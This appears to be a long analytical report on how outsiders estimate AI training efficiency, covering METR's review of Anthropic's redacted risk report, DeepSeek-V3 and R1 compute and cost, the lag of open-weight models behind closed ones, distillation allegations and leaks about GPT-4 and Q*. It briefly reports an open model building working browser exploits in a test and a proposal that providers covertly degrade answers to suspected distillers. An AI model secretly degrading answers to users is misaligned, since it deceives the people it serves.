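A better figure may already exist, since Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, along with key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had justified the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and also called the redacted details commercially sensitive. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,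 so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Outside reviewers with this kind of access can correct a company's public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the report expressed less certainty, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

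Publishing figures can also give others data to use. METR's chart includes AECI scores for internal models, and dprkay redrew it in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted the points well. That multiple is a little below METR's 1.9 but inside its interval. Nobody can do the same with the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress. METR said that readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

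That trust depends partly on METR's independence. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

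Anthropic may since have published some of the withheld material. Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information, suspected in November that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's pretraining losses, which the company published in December. Outside estimators now have those losses, but to calculate an efficiency gain they still need to know how much compute was used to reach each one.

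## Did DeepSeek-V3 and R1 reveal a sudden gain or an existing one?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the kind of training compute figures that OpenAI and Anthropic do not. Its DeepSeek-V3 model took about a twelfth of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability released five months earlier. DeepSeek had developed most of the methods in public over the year before late January 2025, when many investors and commentators treated this as a sudden breakthrough. When DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, OpenAI was already selling a similar one.

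### A year of papers

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design a year before the markets reacted. A 16-billion-parameter model with this design matched an ordinary DeepSeek model trained on the same text while using about 40% of the computation. In an early test at 145 billion parameters, the design performed about as well as the company's ordinary 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the computation, and possibly only 18.2%. DeepSeek released the smaller model, so other researchers could test it.

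| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE paper |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 paper, which adds multi-head latent attention |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early reasoning model |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 and its technical report |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall about 17% |
| September 2025 | *Nature* publishes the R1 paper, with a training cost |

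The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) came out a month before the markets fell and contained everything needed to calculate the model's training compute. It also mentioned R1, because DeepSeek had used an R1 model's reasoning to train the chat version of V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* concludes that DeepSeek had gradually developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called V3 the real innovation and said it should have caught people's attention when it came out, as it had at Anthropic. He told ChinaTalk that many of those who reacted to R1 "had missed many of the previous steps". R1 may have drawn more attention because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, and because it came from China.

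So part of the delay was inattention, and researchers were also slow to build on the work. *Towards Economical Inference*, which presents a method for adding latent attention to other companies' models, appeared in February 2025, nine months after the DeepSeek-V2 paper.

Carelessness explains only part of the delay, though. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that V3's most important techniques work best at large scale. In January 2024, a careful reader had good evidence of a saving in a 16-billion-parameter model, but only a preliminary result for anything larger. V3 was the first public proof that all the techniques worked together in a model comparable to the best closed ones.

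### How the savings work

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all of the model's parameters. V3 splits most of its parameters into blocks called experts, with 257 in nearly every layer. One expert processes every token. For each token, the model also scores the other 256 and uses the eight with the highest scores. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, are therefore active for any one token and count towards training compute, but the model can store knowledge in all of them.

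Dai and colleagues modified the existing mixture-of-experts design by making the experts smaller and more numerous, and by keeping some of them always active to hold common knowledge. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of the resulting 64 allows about 4.4 billion for the same amount of computation.

A mixture of experts can fail if most tokens go to a few experts, because the rest learn little and their chips sit idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty during training, which could make the model worse. V3 instead slightly adjusts the score used to select each expert after every training step, lowering it if the expert was overloaded and raising it if the expert was underused.

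Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a Transformer needs to generate text. A Transformer stores information about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process them all again. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while latent attention compresses these to 576, about 57 times fewer. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run and has little effect on the compute needed for pretraining. But it helps with reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate millions of answers.

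The next saving comes from less precise arithmetic. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, and switching most multiplications to 8 bits can in theory double their speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can ruin the precision of all the others. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. This saves time and money but no training compute, which is counted in operations regardless of their precision.

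R1's gain came from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek gave V3's base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and had it write 16 answers to each. A program checked them, and as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers in the right format.) The training then compares each answer with the others in its group:

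advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A common older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that model.

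DeepSeek first applied this without human-written examples of reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1, which went through several more training stages, scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

### A twelfth of the compute

The rule of thumb gives V3's pretraining compute as 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

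| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama / V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.6 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |

Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so almost all of the difference comes from the number of active parameters. Each chip averaged roughly 340 trillion operations per second in both cases, based on pretraining compute divided by chip-hours. The 8-bit arithmetic should have made V3's chips faster, but they had to keep sending tokens to experts on other chips, which probably offset the gain.

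The difference matters legally because Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while V3 used a third of the threshold.

How V3 compares with Llama depends on the test. DeepSeek ran both base models with its own software, and V3 led by 64.4% to 52.8% on MMLU-Pro and by 61.6% to 49.0% on a mathematics benchmark. It was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 0.548 bits per byte against 0.542. Measuring loss per byte allows for differences between tokenizers. DeepSeek had also raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data since V2, so part of V3's lead may come from training on material like the tests. The efficiency gain is therefore a little under 11.6-fold when measured by text prediction and larger on most benchmarks.

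Contamination could also have helped V3. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with benchmark questions, but acknowledges that reworded questions could have got through. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. To the extent that V3 learned from these answers, it benefited from compute that someone else had paid for.

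### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek counted 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching V3 to handle long texts and 5,000 for later training. The total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or test runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the training of the R1 model that V3 learned from.

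The report describes some of the test runs. DeepSeek trained six models about the size of V2, on roughly half a trillion to a trillion tokens each, to test 8-bit arithmetic, the new way of balancing experts, and a method that predicts two tokens at a time. If no run covered two tests, the six would have used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or a sixth as much as V3. The failed experiments that DeepSeek did not describe would add to that total.

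The main run used 2,048 chips. Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth around $1 billion. If so, the run used about 4% of them. The widely made comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions spent by American companies was therefore between the cost of one training run and the budgets of whole companies.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the figure. Epoch AI found it plausible, since 2,048 chips could have done 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 55 days at only about 23% of their peak speed. If anything, the cost was high for a model of this design. Amodei notes that anyone can verify V3's size from the released parameters, but not the number of training tokens.

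R1's cost took longer to come out. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million. DeepSeek disclosed the actual cost eight months after R1's release, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. It was $294,000 for 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the hours used to train V3.

Epoch AI's estimate was only about three times too high in dollars, but it was much further off in FLOP. Epoch AI had to guess the batch size from DeepSeek's earlier work, and assumed that R1-Zero was trained for 8,000 steps with about 65,000 answers each. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about a hundredth as many answers in total. If the answers had the average length that Epoch AI assumed, its estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP should have been about 6 × 10²¹. If they were longer, the estimate would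 still be too high, but by less.

The cost estimate was closer because a second error partly cancelled the first. The chips must have run at no more than a few percent of their peak speed, and Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistic. So for eight months, even careful outsiders misjudged the compute for this stage by a factor of perhaps 30 to 100, even though the model was unusually well documented.

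### Was V3 a break in the trend?

The case for a sudden gain rests on the comparison with Llama. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, estimated from chip-hours that the gain was about elevenfold, but cautioned that the chips and several methods differed. An 11.6-fold gain in the five months between the two releases would compound to roughly 360-fold in a year, far above any credible estimate of the general pace of efficiency gains.

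Llama 3.1 405B is a poor starting point for a trend, however, because Meta chose an ordinary design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. DeepSeek's paper of January 2024 had already shown how much extra compute that choice could require. The figures from its largest test, 28.5% and 18.2% of an ordinary model's compute, correspond to 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold savings.

Dividing 11.6 by those figures leaves a gain of about 2.1 to 3.3 times from everything else, including better data. At the published rates of 2.8 and 6 times a year, the expected gain over five months would be 1.5 to 2.1 times. V3's gain is somewhat larger, but the excess is small for such a rough calculation, which combines savings measured on different models, so there is little sign of a break from the trend.

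### Was V3 on trend?

In January 2025 Amodei argued that V3's low training cost was "on-trend at best". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained 9 to 12 months earlier, had cost "a few $10M's". Amodei guessed that training efficiency improved fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a quarter to a third as much by January. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by what he estimated as a factor of two in compute, so it should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

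The eightfold figure is a little high, which favors the argument. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, which Amodei counts as 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time, or 4.5 to 6.3 with the allowance for lower quality. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and shows what Sonnet must have cost for V3's $5.6 million to be exactly on trend.

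| Yearly gain | Expected saving | Sonnet's cost if V3 was on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 3.6 to 4.7× | $20–26 million |
| 4× | 4.5 to 6.3× | $25–35 million |
| 6× | 5.7 to 8.9× | $32–50 million |

"A few" tens of millions could mean any amount in the last column. If Sonnet cost $20 million, V3 was on the slowest of these trends and behind the other two, but if it cost $50 million, V3 was ahead of all but the fastest. V3 could easily have been on trend, but the argument's inputs are too vague to show that it was. The calculation also uses dollars, so cheaper hardware may account for part of the expected saving.

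Amodei had reasons to play down V3, because he ran a competitor and was arguing in the same essay that DeepSeek's success did not weaken the case for export controls on chips. Still, the comparison with Sonnet is better than the one with Llama in one respect, because Sonnet was near the frontier in efficiency as well as ability. If Anthropic paid about $2 per chip-hour and got as much work from each chip as Meta did, $20–50 million would have bought 1.2 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, though Sonnet was probably the better model.

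### Did closed companies already have the gain?

The same figures suggest that Anthropic did not yet have V3's efficiency in early 2024. Sonnet cost roughly 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3, and Amodei's allowance for quality explains only a factor of two. Anthropic would have closed most or all of the remaining gap by December if its efficiency improved fourfold a year. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency, but based this on how good their models were, without knowing how much compute they had used.

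Amodei left open whether other companies had already discovered DeepSeek's innovations, writing that they would soon apply any that were new to them. He singled out V3's handling of memory and its use of mixture-of-experts as particularly innovative.

The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 allow a rough check. If either company had learned from V3 how to train far more efficiently, and had applied this to training runs of the same size, its loss should have dropped noticeably in 2025. OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat until February 2026, more than a year after V3. Anthropic's fell somewhat faster after February 2025 than before, but with no obvious sudden drop.

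This fits the view that both companies already had similar methods, but there are other explanations. The companies may have used the savings to make models smaller and cheaper, which would not appear in the losses. OpenAI's trouble scaling up pretraining may also have kept it from benefiting. Anthropic's upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models is 30 times V3's compute and is weak evidence of the company's efficiency in 2024.

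The evidence that a closed company had already made the gain is much stronger for R1. OpenAI had released o1-preview four months before R1, and there had been rumours of such a model before that. Amodei considered R1 essentially a replication of o1, and much less interesting as engineering than V3. But OpenAI had not published its recipe. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the LessWrong thread about his essay, asked whether the big companies had already known that R1-Zero's simple approach would work, or whether Amodei was playing it down. OpenAI may have used a more complicated method to build o1. If its method was similar, though, OpenAI was using it at least four months before outsiders had a recipe and a year before they had a reliable cost figure.

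## Do open-weight releases shorten the delay?

Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders cannot do the same for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Open-weight models therefore provide the firmest public evidence of how much training compute an ability requires. But an open model can provide it only after catching up with a closed one. In 2026, catching up has taken roughly two to nine months, depending on the models and how evaluators compare them.

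### What the weights show

An open-weight release contains all the model's parameters and a description of its architecture. Outsiders can use these to work out the total number of parameters, the number active for each token and the design of each layer. They can also run the model on their own machines, under conditions the developer doesn't control.

After the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly.

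UK AISI and CAISI had less freedom when they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the hosting setup limited them to a selection of their cybersecurity tests. They based their overall estimate of the model's cyber ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than for other models.

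Open weights also help separate technical progress from pricing decisions. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate that the efficiency of running models improves threefold each year.

The files don't include the training text or show how many tokens the model trained on, how many earlier runs failed, or whether the model learned from another model's answers. The token count matters most for estimating compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) includes Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December 2026 with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. At six operations per active parameter, training takes 3.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Ergo would have taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 15 trillion training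 tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁵ with 40 trillion. It would cross the European threshold at about 30 trillion tokens, but outsiders can't tell from the weights alone whether it did.

Guessing a model's token count from older models is risky. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. While that trend lasts, an estimate based on last year's ratio will put the compute at about a third of the true figure, and the ability will seem to need less compute than anyone has shown to be enough.

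### An upper bound on compute

A developer may release a closed model without disclosing its training compute. If an open model with known training compute later reaches the same level of ability, its compute is an upper bound on what that level requires. Outside estimators can find this bound without knowing the closed model's compute, so the overestimates that Anthropic described can't affect it.

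The table gives three such matches from Epoch AI's data of May 2026, with each model's score on its capability index in brackets.

| Closed model | Released | Open model | Released | Later by | Open model's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated version (142.2) | May 2025 | 3 months | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| OpenAI o3 (147.3) | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | January 2026 | 9 months | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
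| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | April 2026 | 8 months | No estimate |

If Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training Kimi K2.5 is right, a little over half the European threshold is enough compute for a score like o3's. An ordinary efficiency estimate also depends on the training compute of an earlier model. For example, xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure it labels speculative. Dividing that by the Kimi K2.5 figure gives an 86-fold gain in under seven months. If the Grok 4 figure is ten times too high, the gain is only about ninefold, but the upper bound on the compute needed for a score like o3's is still 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

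The bound depends on the match being real. Kimi K2.5's score has a range of 145 to 155, and contamination could have raised the score. The bound also requires a compute figure for the open model. Epoch AI's data had none for Kimi K2.6, so that match gave no bound, even though anyone could download the weights.

The compute actually needed may be far below the bound. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest amount of compute that had produced a guessing-adjusted score of 15% on MMLU-Pro. Between early 2023 and early 2025, it fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. A search limited to major developers would have missed most of that fall, though specialization or the use of larger teacher models may explain part of it.

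A match also doesn't show what the leading company can now do with the same compute. The leader may have needed less from the start, and it has had months to improve its methods since. One rare hint comes from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 140.8 in August 2025, slightly below the score DeepSeek had reached in May with less compute. OpenAI may have had no large advantage at that scale, but it also had little reason to put its best methods into a model that competitors could study.

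### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated that the best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for noisy scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the two models as level if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient, and the gap rose to six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

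Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index, but Stewart reports that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. The gap between open and closed models was eight points, so the change should make little difference.

CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method resembles the Rosetta Stone index, but rates the difficulty of each question instead of each benchmark and gives the five subject areas equal weight. Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

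Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the seven-month-old Opus 4.5. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

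The newest figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and from Raschka, who used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Raschka measured the time from when a public closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public.

| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available each day | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
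| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | July 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | November 2026 | 2 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | December 2026 | 6 months |

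Some of the disagreement comes from how evaluators choose the starting date. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored above GPT-5, from August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Its lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5's release but five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro is counted from the release of GPT-5, the model V4 Pro most resembled in CAISI's tests. Epoch AI's rule gives a later starting date, but Epoch AI also compares its eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

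The longer count is the right one for the upper bound, because outsiders first saw GPT-5's level of ability in August 2025 and no open model matched it until April 2026.

The choice of benchmark matters about as much. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. It matched Claude Opus 4.8 at 91% on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, but scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61% on CAISI's private software test. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding.

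The contrast was sharper for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, the British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Both results can be right, because building web pages and breaking into networks are different skills, but neither supports a claim about general ability.

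Gaps also grow between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. An average over many days, such as Epoch AI's, includes this waiting time, while a test of a newly released model doesn't.

Results from private tests give a sounder bound because they are less likely to include a false match, which would make the bound false. They suggest a wait of six months or more.

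### How long the evidence takes

All these gaps start when a company releases a closed model. In the data filter example, the developer released its model eight months after first using the filter. If an open model takes another six to nine months to match it and testing takes one more, the upper bound arrives 15 to 18 months after first use, compared with 14 months for the statistical estimate.

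Open-weight releases therefore don't shorten the delay when outsiders already have a good compute estimate for the closed model. They help when the developer keeps its compute secret, because a sound estimate might otherwise take years or never come. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's two months became normal, the bound would arrive after about 11 months, before the statistical estimate, but the two-month figure comes from one model on one index.

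Testing is a small part of the delay. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and the first results for Kimi K3 took a week.

### Does distillation break the bound?

When a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, some of its ability comes from the compute used to train the stronger model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The six include DeepSeek and Moonshot, which made all the open models in the table of matches. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of requests. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it greatly reduced their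 costs and development time.

Reuters reported in November 2026, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one of several reasons Chinese models had narrowed the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason.

Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek-V3 trained on, but the experiments with practice questions showed that a small amount of the right material can raise scores a great deal, so the number of tokens doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek's early mixture-of-experts tests provide better evidence for other factors. They compared models trained on the same text, so distillation can't explain the savings. By Raschka's count, Amazon, which the advisory doesn't name, was about four months further behind at release than Moonshot. That gap is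 consistent with distillation having helped Moonshot, but the two companies differ in many other ways.

If Kimi K2.5 could not have reached its score without answers from a model like GPT-5, its own training compute of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be much too low as a measure of what it takes to build the ability from scratch. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the two models together would have taken about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 12 times Kimi K2.5's compute alone.

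A regulator, however, usually wants to know how much compute the next developer would need. That developer can also send questions to GPT-5 or download Kimi K2.5, so the lower figure is the relevant one. It would remain relevant under a compute cap, since a ban on large new training runs doesn't remove the existing models that new ones can learn from. The figure is much less informative about abilities that no existing model has.

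Distillation is a bigger problem for trends. If followers use more of it each year, their compute needs fall faster than training methods improve, and outsiders will overestimate the efficiency gain. Outsiders could make the opposite error if American companies manage to stop distillation. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies want providers to subtly alter their answers when they are confident a request is malicious distillation, without telling the user. If that works, open models will need more time or compute to catch up, and efficiency gains will appear to slow even if nobody's methods have got worse.

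### Will companies keep releasing weights?

Some of the companies that supplied the best evidence have become less open. Meta, whose Llama models underpin the Rosetta Stone estimate, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API, so outsiders can send it questions but can't download it. Alibaba has done the same with some of its strongest Qwen models. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for the downloadable Qwen3-235B (4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) "likely" and its estimate for the API-only Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP) "speculative".

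Other companies have filled the gap for now. Moonshot and Z.ai released leading open models in 2026, and Amazon joined them in December. But the evidence about models near the frontier now comes from a few companies, mostly Chinese, and any of them could decide not to release the weights of its next model.

Licence terms matter less for measuring training efficiency than for commercial use. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as restricted and Kimi K2.5, from two months later, as unrestricted, but it scored both and estimated their compute. A licence that banned testing or publishing the results would be a real obstacle. It would also be an obstacle if developers stopped stating token counts, even if the weights stayed free to download.

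A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could also reduce the supply. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. These companies had been able to use Nvidia chips in such data centres abroad without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Matches would then come later and less often, but they might give tighter bounds, because companies short of chips have more reason to save compute.

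Safety concerns may also lead governments to discourage open releases. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it, and AISI notes that users can remove its safeguards. In a controlled test described by Stewart, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An open release that shows outsiders a dangerous ability needs little compute also gives them that ability. A regulator could avoid this by getting compute figures and test results directly from developers, without waiting for a release.

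## What can leaks, rumours and staff moves tell an outside estimator?

Information also leaves AI companies through their staff, who talk to friends at other companies, change employers and sometimes speak to journalists. An outside estimator can hear of an efficiency gain this way before any model that uses it is public. But the account often lacks the numbers needed for an estimate, and the developer rarely confirms it.

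### How fast industrial secrets escape

Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms to estimate how quickly rivals learn about a firm's work. Rivals generally learned of development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, and of how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004) counts that year from the end of the product or process's development.

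The firms were a random sample of companies that did a lot of research, in ten manufacturing industries by one later account and thirteen by another. Details of new products leaked at similar speeds across the industries. In all but one of the ten, the median firm said this took six to twelve months, according to Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987).

Copying an invention takes longer than learning about it. Levin and colleagues asked firms in about 130 lines of business how long they would need to duplicate a rival's work. For a major new process without a patent, the median answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 lines. For a typical unpatented process, the most common answer was six months to a year. A training method is more like a process than a product, because customers see only the model's answers and can't take the method apart as they could a product.

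These figures depend on firms knowing what their rivals knew. *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System* (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021) used a 2014 survey in Flanders that repeated Mansfield's questions. Of 423 firms, 65% said that important research decisions had leaked, but only 82 estimated how long the leaks took. Their estimates averaged 14.9 months; 10% reported less than six months and 30% reported 18 months or more. Firms had found the timing question difficult in trial interviews, and they can't date a leak they never noticed. Still, the agreement with Mansfield is some evidence that about a year is typical in manufacturing, though neither survey covered AI developers.

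### GPT-4's architecture

In June 2023, George Hotz, founder of the driving startup Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes a reply by Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software PyTorch. Chintala may have heard the same, and guessed that such information was "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud".

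*GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a paid SemiAnalysis report published on 10 July, gave a fuller account, and its details soon leaked. It described 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two used for each token. Its total of roughly 1.8 trillion parameters was almost the same as Hotz's, but Hotz gave no token count and didn't say how many parameters were active. An estimator who assumed that all of them were, and guessed the right number of tokens, would have put the training compute at 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times the July report's figure of about 2.15 × 10²⁵.

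The July figures are consistent with each other. LMU Munich's *Leaked Details on GPT-4* lists 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule gives 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reported hardware, about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips used for 90 to 100 days, gives the same total if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because whoever supplied the total may have calculated it from the other figures. At least one figure was probably wrong, since the summary puts one forward pass at 560 trillion operations, but 280 billion parameters need only about 560 *billion* per token.

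The July report came about 11 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and four months after its release. More than three years later, OpenAI has neither confirmed the leaked figures nor published its own, so the leak's accuracy is still unknown. Outsiders already knew the design from published research, but they learned from the leak that OpenAI had apparently used it in its best model, and roughly how much compute that model had taken.

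### From Q* to o1

*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, November 2023) cited two unnamed people who said OpenAI staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. OpenAI then acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email, according to Fortune (2023). Q* could reportedly solve basic mathematics problems, which suggested an ability to reason.

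OpenAI released o1-preview about ten months after the Q* rumour. DeepSeek published an open account of how to train a similar model four months after that, and the first reliable cost figure for that method came 22 months after the rumour. If Q* was an early stage of o1, as seems likely, the rumour indicated the general direction of research well before the public evidence did.

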